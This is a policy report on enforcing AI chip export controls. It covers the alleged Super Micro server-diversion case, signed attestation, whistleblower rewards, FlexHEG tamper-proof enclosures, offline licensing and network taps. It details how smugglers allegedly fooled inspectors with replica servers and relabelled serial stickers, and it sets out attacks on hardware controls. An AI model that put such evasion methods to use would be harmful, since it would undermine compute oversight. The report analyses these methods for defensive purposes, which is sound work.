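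Lawmakers also have to decide who is responsible after a resale. Under current US rules, Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers are generally not liable for what a reseller's customers do, unless they knew the reseller meant to divert the chips. But they must investigate warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning about them. Location data could make these rules much more effective. If a reseller's last 2,000 chips all stopped responding to location checks a week after delivery, a supplier that sold it another 2,000 would struggle to claim ignorance.

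This works only if somebody has the data and a duty to act on it. When chips change hands several times, each owner may assume that another is reporting on the chips. CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location and reporting when it is somewhere else. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. BIS or a third party would be a better choice than the designer, for the same reason that Nvidia should not run the servers.

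Penalties also have to reach the people who profit. If a shell company would gain $20 million by diverting a shipment and has a 95% chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed about $21 million to deter it. BIS can fine foreign companies, but a fine does little to deter a shell company with no money, and a criminal case against its owners may require extradition. More practical penalties might include a deposit that the buyer loses if the chips disappear, or a ban on further sales to everyone involved. Better detection would make these penalties more effective, but it cannot replace them.

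Even a quick alarm may come too late to recover the chips. If the chips in a shipment stop responding on Monday and an inspector arrives two weeks later, they may already be running in China. The alarm is then mainly useful for stopping the next shipment, which matters most when smugglers depend on repeated purchases from the same suppliers. Foster wants to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a verified licence before an advanced chip could connect, so that a smuggled chip would be less useful to its recipient.

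## The Super Micro indictment: dummy servers, export law and whistleblowers

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with diverting AI servers to China and staging thousands of fake ones to deceive inspectors. The men worked for or with Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. None of the checks prosecutors describe used the chips' own signing keys. If the allegations are true, the case shows how export enforcement can fail when it relies only on documents, labels and people.

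### Allegations, one guilty plea and a pending trial

Prosecutors outline the scheme in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives at a Southeast Asian company ("Company-1") to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro shipped the servers to Taiwan and then to Company-1, which allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

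Company-1 allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

So far, only Sun has admitted guilt. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Sun also pleaded not guilty but changed his plea in October, as Holloway reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in Nvidia chip smuggling case* (2026). He admitted conspiring to violate export-control laws, but his plea does not prove the charges against anyone else.

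On 8 December, prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive. They allege that he arranged shipments to China for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. As of that date, Liaw was awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao were fugitives, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, says the men deceived the company too.

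The Justice Department did not explain in March what had prompted the investigation. In December, Attorney General Todd Blanche said it had been running "for over a year", so it had started by early December 2025 and may have begun before the Commerce Department inspected Company-1's servers that month. Without knowing what prompted the investigation, outsiders cannot tell which protection, if any, exposed the scheme.

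### How six protections performed

The first protection was the export licence, which the United States requires for sending advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to China or Hong Kong. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had one. An application would have given the Commerce Department a chance to refuse, but the alleged scheme got around the requirement by naming Company-1 as the final user. The requirement makes unlicensed exports illegal, but it cannot by itself reveal a false destination.

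An auditor can check whether goods moved as declared by comparing invoices and customs filings with the carrier's tracking data and the buyer's warehouse records. Here, many of those records may have matched, because the servers did go to Taiwan and then to Company-1, and the alleged lie was about what happened next. Avellar and Grunewald expect document checks to work on their own only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication. They add that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the authority to make these checks, but that it is unclear how systematically it does so.

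Customer checks are meant to catch buyers who are secretly acting for someone else. Warning signs include orders that don't fit the buyer's stated needs and equipment unsuited to the declared location. Company-1 allegedly answered such doubts with false leases that made it appear to have enough data-centre space for its purchases.

The checks seem to have worked better against Megaspeed, at least at first. Super Micro put a hold on it around late February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), and Nvidia put it on a no-sell list in June. But Liaw allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers that were really for Megaspeed. More thorough checks could search corporate filings for hidden owners, but they would miss a front company that orders on the real buyer's behalf and has no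 ownership link to it.

Super Micro's compliance staff may have come close to stopping the scheme. As Company-1's purchases grew, they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the March indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to remove the holds and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. The staff noticed a real warning sign but apparently lacked the power to act on it. It would be safer if only someone outside the sales department could lift a hold and any dispute went to independent directors. Super Micro's independent directors are now investigating the alleged conduct and the company's wider export compliance programme.

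On-site inspection should have revealed that the servers were gone. For an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working replicas. Before the Commerce Department's inspection in December, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and reattach them to replicas and boxes. One defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether it worked. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations, and prosecutors are using the images as evidence.

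The last protection, criminal liability, is meant to deter people who think they can get past the others. The three conspiracy charges carry a combined maximum of 30 years in prison, as Scribner reported in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026). That threat did not deter Sun. The prosecution has led to two arrests and a guilty plea, but only after most of the alleged shipments, and two of the four people charged remain at large.

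Prosecutors in other countries can sometimes reach suspects whom US prosecutors cannot. In a separate case in August 2026, Taiwan charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, over AI server exports to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

### The same people behind most of the evidence

These protections look like several independent layers, but if prosecutors are right, a small group influenced the evidence for most of them.

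| Protection | Evidence it depended on | Who allegedly influenced that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | The declared buyer and destination | The defendants and Company-1 |
| Customer checks | End-user records and leases | The defendants and Company-1 |
| Compliance holds and audits | Internal approvals and the auditor's findings | Liaw, Chang and Company-1 |
| On-site inspection | Servers, boxes and labels in the warehouse | Sun, another broker and Company-1 |

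Several checks can fail together if the same insiders can prepare the evidence for all of them. Suppose a document check, a company audit and a government inspection each have a 0.5 chance of exposing a diversion. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or about 0.88. If there is a 0.8 chance that insiders can prepare evidence that passes all three, and the checks otherwise work as before, the chance of exposure falls to 0.2 × 0.88, or about 0.18.

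Evidence from someone with no part in the sale, such as a power company, would have been more useful than another document from Company-1, which would have added little. If a server with eight chips costs $400,000, then $2.5 billion buys 6,250 servers, or 50,000 chips. Nvidia's H100s need roughly 10 megawatts per 10,000 chips, so 50,000 would need about 50 megawatts. Anyone who forged a lease would also need an accomplice at the power company to fake a connection that large.

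Company-1 could have replied that the servers were in storage until its data centre was ready. That might explain a few weeks' delay, but AI chips lose value quickly as new ones come out, so a buyer who kept billions of dollars' worth in boxes for months would deserve a closer look.

### Testing a working chip

Anyone can attach a serial-number sticker, so an inspector who reads 500 of them may be checking only the smuggler's labels. A signed attestation tests whether the machine being inspected contains a chip with the right private key.

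An inspector could choose a server at random, have it switched on, connect her own laptop by cable and request a signed reply from the chip. She would then check the reply against the manufacturer's record for that serial number. A non-working replica cannot reply. If 900 of 1,000 servers are replicas, one random test has a 90% chance of picking a replica, and two tests have about a 99% chance of picking at least one. The inspector must choose the servers herself, because the operator could keep a few genuine ones ready for her.

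According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, the indictment refers to Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, all of which support attestation. A warehouse may not have enough power or cooling to run an AI server for the test, so the inspector may need to move the one she has chosen to a suitable building, keeping it in sight on the way. If it doesn't start, it may only be broken, so she should open it and test several others before concluding that it is fake.

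A more elaborate fake, such as a replica with a hidden modem, could still fool the inspector by passing her question to the real chip in China and returning its answer. She could prevent this by opening the server, disconnecting it from every network and blocking radio signals. These steps would not help if the smuggler had copied the chip's key into another device.

A genuine reply also doesn't show that the chip will still be there the next day. The smuggler in Malaysia whom CNAS describes installed real chips for inspectors, then shipped them to China. Detecting this would require repeated location checks or recalls. Attestation can't identify the customer either. A company in China could use the chips over the internet while they stayed in the approved building, so the inspector would still need the data centre's customer records.

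### Liability after a resale

A manufacturer's liability for a resold chip depends mainly on whether it knew of a planned diversion. It must look into warning signs, so it cannot, for example, tell sales staff to keep customers from discussing what they will do with the chips.

The reseller is liable too, even if it is foreign. Avellar and Grunewald quote the government's principle that "the law follows the goods", which means US controls still apply after a chip leaves the country and changes owners.

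Proving what a seller knew can be hard when several companies stand between the manufacturer and the final user, because each distributor or reseller can say that it believed the next buyer's documents. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that two senior people at the manufacturer knew the destination and helped to hide it, which makes their messages important evidence. In a sale without such messages, a manufacturer may escape liability because nobody can show that it knew.

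A more useful rule might require sellers to keep evidence that they checked. For a large order, this could include the power company's confirmation of the buyer's power supply, and signed replies from a random sample of the chips after installation. A seller with neither would find it harder to claim that it had investigated a warning sign. The rule would burden honest sellers, so it makes most sense for large orders and for countries with a high risk of smuggling.

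### Private auditors for an agency with few resources

BIS lacks the resources to visit every buyer. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for the 2027 financial year, less than the value of the servers that Company-1 allegedly diverted in those few weeks of 2025. Avellar and Grunewald say that even this amount would leave the agency short of resources, and that its technology is outdated.

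One response is to let BIS accredit private auditors, though no such system exists yet. The auditors could trace shipments, inspect data centres, and review whether exporters had properly checked their customers. Exporters could pay for this as a condition of selling advanced chips, so the number of auditors could grow with exports. BIS would still need enough staff to supervise the auditors and act on what they found.

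The main danger, illustrated by the alleged "friendly" auditor, is that an auditor chosen and paid by the exporter may lose business by reporting a violation. It would be safer for exporters to pay into a common fund and for BIS to assign an auditor to each inspection at random. Random assignment would also make it harder for a smuggler to know in advance whom to bribe. The auditor should report directly to BIS so that nobody at the exporter could soften the findings first.

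BIS could also repeat a random sample of inspections. If it repeated 5%, an auditor who falsely cleared 20 sites in a year would have about a 64% chance of having at least one of them inspected again. The repeat inspection has to use a different method, or the same replicas may fool both teams. For example, if auditors mostly read serial numbers, BIS should request signed replies from working chips. BIS could also test auditors by secretly planting a replica in a data centre, with the owner's consent.

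Even formally independent auditors might not get access, because a buyer abroad might turn them away or its government might object to foreign inspections. The sales contract could require access and let the seller stop further shipments if the buyer refuses. This gives a buyer that wants more chips a good reason to cooperate, but it has little effect on one that has already received everything it ordered.

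### Rewards and protection for whistleblowers

Many people may have seen part of the alleged scheme, including whoever built the thousands of replica servers, the workers who repacked servers in unmarked boxes, and the Super Micro compliance staff who had put shipments on hold. A report from any of them could have given investigators a lead that did not depend on the defendants' documents or on what inspectors saw in the warehouse.

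In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward such reports, and sent it to the House of Representatives. Press reports in December listed three other export-control bills in the annual defence package, so this one will probably need to pass by another route.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, already runs a programme of this kind. In large cases, it pays informants 10–30% of the money it collects. At those rates, a $100 million export fine would earn an informant $10–30 million, enough to compensate most people for losing a career. A percentage is less attractive when the violator is a shell company, because the informant gets nothing if the fine can't be collected. A fixed minimum reward for information that stops a shipment would therefore be a useful addition for chip smuggling cases.

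Informants also need to report early, because chips that reach China are hard to recover. An informant whose reward grows with the fine may wait for the violation to get bigger, and paying more for early reports would discourage this. Large rewards will also attract weak or malicious tips, which BIS would need staff to sort through. Some tips would be quick to test, since an inspector can request signed replies from the suspect servers.

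Money does not remove the risk of retaliation. A Super Micro employee who reported Liaw would have been accusing a co-founder and board member. Reporting to a manager might have exposed the employee without stopping the shipments. Whistleblowers therefore need a way to report to BIS without going through their employer, preferably using a lawyer who can keep their names secret. Even then, if only three people knew about a hold, their employer could probably guess who had reported its removal. The law should also let employees who are fired for reporting recover their jobs or lost pay.

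Those protections work best for employees in the United States. A warehouse worker in Southeast Asia may have seen more than anyone at Super Micro's headquarters, but a US court can do little if a local employer fires or threatens that worker. Help with relocation, or an agreement with the local government to protect informants, might help that worker more than a larger reward years later.

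## FlexHEG: a sealed processor that needs inspections and shared control

Attestation and location checks both fail if a chip's owner can open the machine and copy its signing key. Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) would make such tampering much harder by sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip does. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first part of a three-part report for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. They still expect the design to need inspections, a chip registry and intelligence work, and they suggest that several governments could share control of its rules.

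### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

The second processor, called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read everything that goes in or out. It checks this activity against a claim or a rule and signs the result with its private key. Because it is much simpler than an AI chip, its designers could publish the full design without revealing the chip maker's trade secrets. Most of the code behind Nvidia's confidential computing, by comparison, is closed.

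The secure enclosure surrounds both processors. If its sensors detect tampering, a circuit erases the processors' secrets, including the signing key. The circuit can also destroy the AI chip, for example by blowing thousands of tiny fuses. The circuit is independent of the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

FlexHEG can work in two ways. For verification, the owner requests signed statements about its work and can decide not to share them. For enforcement, the guarantee processor blocks work that breaks the rules or lacks a licence (compliance-locking).

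### Counting the operations in one training run

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second part of the report, explains how the device could check that the computation that goes into a model stays within a limit. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and a developer trains a model on thousands of sealed chips.

The developer switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory. Each guarantee processor then sets its count to zero. Whenever a chip sends results to another chip, its guarantee processor attaches a log of every chip that contributed to those results and how many operations each one performed. The receiving chip's guarantee processor merges this log with its own, keeping the higher number for each chip.

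Separate entries for each chip prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B's total would be 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log has separate entries of 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

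The developer might try to cheat by training a model up to the limit, then loading it into a new run as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor records a fingerprint of all incoming data. An auditor can then confirm where the data came from, or the rules can require proof that it is at least three months old. With that delay, reaching 10²⁷ operations through ten permitted runs would take at least 27 months.

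The guarantee processor also needs an accurate count of the operations on its own chip. It could use the chip's performance counters, instructions or power consumption, and repeat a random sample of the calculations to check that the chip did what it reported. At the end, the developer gets a certificate that the model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The certificate doesn't reveal the exact number or how the model works. A device that enforces the limit also blocks any step that would exceed it.

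Counting operations is one of the easier checks. Checking whether a run used a particular training method would require a detailed record of the computation, and 100,000 chips could produce about a gigabyte of such records every second. Petrie and Aarne think this kind of check needs substantial research.

### Four ways to add FlexHEG to AI chips

Petrie and Aarne compare four options.

| Option | When it could be ready | Works with existing chips? | Main weakness |
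|---|---|---|---|
| Build it into new chips or their circuit boards | 3.7–7.9 years after the chip maker starts work, including the time to replace older chips | No | Depends heavily on the chip maker |
| Add a separate part, such as a new network card | 2–4 years if integration is straightforward | Yes | Easier to disconnect from the chip |
| Update the firmware of processors already on the chip | 2–4 years if integration is straightforward | Yes | Relies on the chip's existing security |
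| Run software in a trusted execution environment | Soonest, since companies are already developing it | Yes, if the chip supports it | Cannot stop the owner from running other software |

As a rough guide, they would accept a 1–2% increase in costs in typical cases, 5% if regulation required the system, and 20% if it had high-level support. Encryption is one significant expense. They estimate that encrypting all the data an H100 exchanges with the wider network would take computing power equal to about 0.5% of the chip's own. Encrypting the faster links to neighbouring chips would take 3%, and encrypting all traffic to the chip's memory would take 11%.

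This is one reason they favour the network card, which other companies can also replace without redesigning the AI chip. But data that stays within a server or rack doesn't pass through the card. The card could read the chip's memory directly, though a sophisticated attacker might fake those readings. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* suggests placing a small open-source chip beneath the memory, where it could monitor the traffic directly. That would make the readings harder to fake, but manufacturers would have to build the chip into new hardware.

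The 2025 report's target of large-scale deployment by 2027 is no longer realistic for the built-in version. If a chip maker started in January 2027, the report's estimates imply that chips with FlexHEG would replace older ones in frontier development between late 2030 and late 2034. Until then, verification would depend on retrofits and on protections outside the hardware.

### Enclosures and prototypes

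The simplest enclosure would use seals, locks and cameras, much like a nuclear storage site. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting these to data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years. Even the cameras may need development. Avellar and Grunewald report that the IAEA's purpose-built models are not commercially available. They found an off-the-shelf camera with a security chip, but could not confirm that it records the time and place in its footage.

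A stronger enclosure has a fine mesh of wires in its walls. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties, which battery-powered sensors can detect. Alternatively, the device can derive its signing key from tiny irregularities in the mesh, so that damage to the mesh destroys the key. This method needs no battery but may take several seconds to detect an attack.

Cooling and repairs make this harder. An Nvidia B200 chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid may have to pass through the enclosure, and a probe could enter through any opening. Hardware also fails often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and most of the unexpected ones came from hardware faults. Operators could seal a whole rack with spare chips inside so they rarely need to open it, but one successful break-in would then expose every chip in the rack.

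The best evidence about strong enclosures comes from much smaller devices. In 2025, four security devices from IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating under the US standard FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and say the cost per device is hard to estimate.

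FlexHEG is at a much earlier stage. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, given a concerted research effort. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described a project to build a demonstration unit from standard parts for under $5,000, but the unit was not intended to meet all the security requirements. In April 2026, Ansari still rated FlexHEG as plausible but lacking a working prototype. Red teams therefore have no complete device to attack, and claims about FlexHEG's security rest mostly on its design and on experience with simpler hardware.

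FlexHEG could reuse some technology for protecting AI models from theft. Under the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the systems that hold a developer's most sensitive models would sit in shielded racks, and their AI chips would protect the models even during a physical attack. FlexHEG would also have to withstand attacks by the developer itself.

### Why enforcement needs stronger protection than verification

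Tamper evidence and random inspections can be enough for verification, because the other parties can respond to any damage, for example by imposing sanctions or leaving the agreement.

Enforcement is harder because it has to work even when the owner no longer cares about being caught. Suppose a state agrees to five years of limits on its chips, then opens the enclosures in the second year and disconnects the guarantee processors. The damage is evidence of the violation, but the chips can now run without the limits. To prevent this, the enclosure must be tamper-proof, meaning that it disables the chip before an attacker can bypass the limits.

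Even for verification, random inspections offer little protection against an owner that needs to alter only a few chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the report, Aarne and Petrie (2025) note that a few compromised chips could be enough to run or modify a model against the rules, and that one could be enough to steal the model. An owner could also report the chips it has opened as lost. Aarne and Petrie suggest refusing to renew missing chips' operating licences, but this works only if the hardware can enforce licences.

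### Four threat models

Petrie and Aarne describe four uses of FlexHEG, each with a different attacker.

| Use | Attacker | Realistic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | A company that wants to avoid detection | A few trusted employees exploit a firmware flaw or alter a small number of chips |
| Verifying a treaty | A state that wants to avoid detection | Hundreds of specialists look for weaknesses, or the state plants one during design |
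| Enforcing a treaty | A state that may break the treaty openly | Thousands of specialists develop an attack that works on all the state's chips |
| Protecting AI models from theft | Outsiders or a rogue employee | Somebody compromises a single device |

The assumption that a company would involve only a few employees may be too optimistic. Petrie and Aarne themselves note that dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

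They argue that FlexHEG is secure enough if getting around it costs more than it is worth to most actors in most circumstances, so it doesn't need to withstand every attack. By that standard, the same device can be secure enough for one use but not for another. Suppose opening an enclosure without leaving traces costs $50,000. A company that needs 20,000 altered chips for a forbidden training run would have to spend $1 billion, which might deter it. A thief who needs one chip to steal a valuable model would pay only $50,000. Exploiting a firmware flaw could be cheaper still, because the same attack might work on every chip.

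Nuclear safeguards are a better precedent than the Biological Weapons Convention, which Petrie and Aarne cite. They say the convention made secret violations more costly even though verification was imperfect. The convention is a poor example because it has no inspection system of its own and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining.

### What the device cannot cover

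Even a perfect enclosure would leave several gaps. The table shows which outside protections the three-part report assumes for each.

| Gap | Protection outside the device | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made without FlexHEG, including older ones | Factory monitoring, a chip registry, data-centre inspections and intelligence | A state hides a stockpile |
| A weakness planted in the design | Published designs and joint international review | Reviewers miss a subtle physical flaw |
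| Compromised manufacturing | Inspectors and cameras in factories, independent testing and close examination of sample devices | An insider interferes with several checks |
| Badly written rules | Regular updates, cautious limits, and inspections or intelligence to provide context | Governments cannot agree on an update |
| Tampering after delivery | Random inspections, cameras and logs of when chips were off | The owner reports the chips as lost |

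Chips made without FlexHEG are probably the largest gap. Even if every new AI chip had the device, states would still own many older ones. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chip makers' records, then retrofitting some of the chips. They expect the census to cover most chips because a few companies own most of them, but they doubt that anyone could prove a government has no secret data centre. States with their own chip factories could also go back to making chips without the device, though this would take time and give others a chance to react.

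Under the FlexHEG proposal, inspectors would examine about one in every thousand finished devices. If a batch included 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would have about a 63% chance of containing at least one. Factories could also assign devices to customers at random, so that a state that had compromised a batch could not arrange to buy it.

States that distrust each other's designs could use two guarantee processors, one from each side, and have the device lock if their outputs disagree. Neither side could then use a hidden function to approve forbidden work unless the other side's processor had the same flaw. But either side could make the device lock by building a processor that deliberately gives wrong answers.

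Rules are difficult to write because a chip cannot detect how people will use its results. A program that searches for security flaws performs the same calculations whether its owner wants to fix the flaws or exploit them. More precise counting would not reveal the owner's intent, though inspectors and intelligence agencies might learn it. Developers could also split a large system into several smaller models that each stay under the limit, although Petrie and colleagues expect this to make the system less capable.

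These outside protections may not be independent of each other. If one international body runs the registry, staffs the factories and assigns the devices, a few corrupt officials could weaken all three. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each major state could also oversee production, which would reduce this risk. Many of the outside protections could be ready sooner than FlexHEG. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that these protections might make the device unnecessary if the main states trust each other enough.

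### Offline licensing as an off-switch

A device that can enforce rules also gives power to whoever sets them. The clearest example is offline licensing, which makes a chip stop or slow down when its licence runs out. An authority signs a licence for a particular chip. The chip checks the signature with a public key stored in its hardware, then counts down the time or work the licence allows. In a RAND proposal that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance.

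The chip does not need an internet connection, because the owner can deliver the licence on a memory stick. The system uses expiring licences instead of a "stop" command because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the command, but cannot forge a renewal without the authority's private key. To switch off a chip, the authority only has to let the current licence expire, which could take up to three months with three-month licences. Shorter licences would work faster but create more work for honest owners and put them at greater risk of a shutdown if a renewal arrived late.

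An owner could attack the licence check by briefly disrupting the chip's power supply at the moment it checks the signature. Ansari describes a proposed defence that spreads thousands of small licence checks across the chip, each controlling part of its circuitry, so that an attacker would have to defeat many checks instead of one. But if they all accept the same authority's signature, anyone who steals the authority's private key can license any chip, however many checks it has.

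### Choosing how many signatures to require

Several states could share control by each holding a private key. A guarantee processor would then accept an update only if enough of them had signed it. Requiring more signatures makes abuse harder, but also makes it easier for a few states to block a necessary update.

Suppose five states hold keys and decide independently. Each has a 0.2 chance of supporting an abusive rule and a 0.2 chance of refusing to sign a justified update.

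| Signatures required | Chance that an abusive rule passes | Chance that a justified update fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

These numbers depend heavily on the states voting independently. If three of the five are allies that always vote together, the chance that an abusive rule passes with three signatures rises from 5.8% to 20%. So major states would probably insist on a veto, as Aarne and Petrie expect.

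A failed update is especially serious if the current rules expire, because every chip could then lock. A state could threaten to withhold its signature unless the others gave in to unrelated demands. Aarne and Petrie suggest a lower threshold for extending the existing rules than for changing them. If new rules need four signatures but an extension needs two, and each state again has a 20% chance of refusing, an extension has a 0.7% chance of failing.

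The lower threshold creates a new way to cheat. Two states could agree to a stricter update in public, then secretly sign an extension of the old rules for some of their own chips. Requiring chips to attest which version they run would help, but the states could claim that the chips running the old version were lost.

Another safeguard is a permanent set of basic rules that a chip falls back on when its current rules expire. The basic rules might always allow small clusters, so that no group of governments could shut down all computing on the chips. However, nobody could reliably fix a flaw in these rules later, because owners could refuse the correction.

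Penalties need a different threshold from updates, because a government punishes an owner by refusing to sign its licence. If a licence needs only one signature from the five states, all five must refuse before the owner's chips stop. If each state has a 20% chance of refusing unfairly, an honest owner would lose its licence 0.03% of the time. If all five must sign, any one of them can stop the chips, and the chance rises to 67%. But under a one-signature rule, an owner that has broken the agreement can keep operating as long as one friendly government signs. Requiring two or three signatures would be a reasonable compromise.

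A veto is most dangerous when one state has found a way around the device. That state could block the update that would fix the flaw, leaving its rivals bound by rules it no longer has to follow. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, because the other states could quickly stop complying once they discovered the cheating. Such an agreement would also give governments less power to abuse.

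### China's questions about the H20 and Nvidia's objection

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator asked for supporting documents and cited calls from US lawmakers for advanced chips to include location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

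A few days later, in August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's position in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in backdoor or kill switch is a vulnerability that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and cited the failure of the Clipper chip as a warning. He also argued that such controls contradict defence in depth, the practice of layering protections so that no single weakness can compromise or shut down a system, because a kill switch creates such a weakness. In his view, features that let people find or erase a lost phone are different because the phone's owner controls them.

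One reply is that a published mechanism is not a secret backdoor, since anyone could examine FlexHEG's design and see what it can do. But the wrong people could still gain control of a known off-switch. Publishing the design also doesn't prove that a finished chip matches it, so other states would still need to inspect production.

A second reply is that Reber considers only how layers protect the owner from attackers, while FlexHEG also protects other parties from the owner. An off-switch can therefore add a layer of protection against a company that breaks the rules while making an honest company's data centre more vulnerable. Policymakers have to weigh these effects, and the objection is strongest where the off-switch would shut down essential services such as hospitals.

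The objection applies most strongly to licences that only one government or company can issue. Whoever controls the signing key could use it as political leverage, and an attacker who destroyed every copy could eventually stop every chip. Sharing control among several states reduces both risks if the threshold is well chosen, but does not remove them, because a flaw in the guarantee processor's firmware could still affect every chip. Ansari similarly notes that putting FlexHEG's enforcement in one processor makes it easier to protect but also creates a single point of failure.

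Verification-only designs largely avoid the objection, because nobody can withhold permission for the chip to run. But if all the chip's data passes through the guarantee processor, a fault there can still cut the chip off. Delay-based location checks that only report a chip's position are less exposed to this risk. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which the company plans to require for some overseas customers, is compatible with Reber's case against kill switches as long as it only reports on chips and cannot disable them. Making the software mandatory is harder to reconcile with his argument about the owner's control.

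The H20 dispute also shows that a state may distrust a foreign chip without proof of a backdoor. Ansari considers remote disablement politically speculative because many states would not accept a control that gives chip-producing countries so much leverage. Even a verification-only device could raise the same suspicion if one country designed and built it. Joint design and production would help reduce that suspicion. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to monitor a data centre's traffic without a processor that both sides trust.

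## Network taps that need no mutually trusted chips

Rival states could rely on FlexHEG only if they trusted its processors. Nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build far simpler electronics that both sides could trust, with little success. Cankaya's 2026 working paper for MIRI avoids this problem by treating the AI chips as untrustworthy and proposing to monitor the cables that connect them to the outside world. A prover that secretly uses its chips still has to get the results out. If the verifier has a record of everything sent over the cables, the results must either appear in that record or leave by a hidden route.

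The equipment would fit into existing data centres. Cankaya wants a design that could be installed within weeks or months and would cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. But he makes physical security a prerequisite. Guards, cameras or sensors have to watch who enters the building, which devices they touch and whether anyone changes the monitoring cables.

### From a request to a stored hash

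The main device is a network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Taps are an established technology. The German stock exchange used 60 of them to record and timestamp traffic on its trading network.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to translate a contract. The request passes the tap on its way to the AI chips, and the translation passes it on the way out. The tap computes a hash of this traffic, a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reproduce with different data. The tap sends only the hash to the verifier, while the prover keeps the data. This hash commitment does not show the verifier the contract, but it prevents the prover from substituting a more innocent version if the verifier asks about the traffic a year later.

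A tap that could interpret the traffic would need complicated software, which is easier to attack. Cankaya therefore prefers fixed circuits that hash groups of data packets without identifying where a request begins or ends. The prover can add a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which request. The manifest could be false, so a later check compares it with the data.

The verifier relies on the tap, but the prover may suspect that the tap secretly sends out more than hashes. An optical splitter addresses this by using fused glass fibres to divide a beam of light, so both sides receive the same signal. It contains no electronics, and inspectors can examine it with a microscope. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and checks that they match what the tap sent. Cankaya calls this "watching the watchers" in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part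 III*.

The tap could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of the light. To prevent this, the hashes pass through a relay controlled by the prover, which converts the light to an electrical signal and back, then sends it on at fixed or random times. The verifier may suspect the relay of changing the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the tap for comparison.

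Hashes do not protect very short messages, because the verifier could hash every possible message and look for a match. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and typically choose each one from about 200,000 options, so the verifier could easily work out a single token from its hash. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or having each hash cover many packets.

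### Re-running the work in an isolated room

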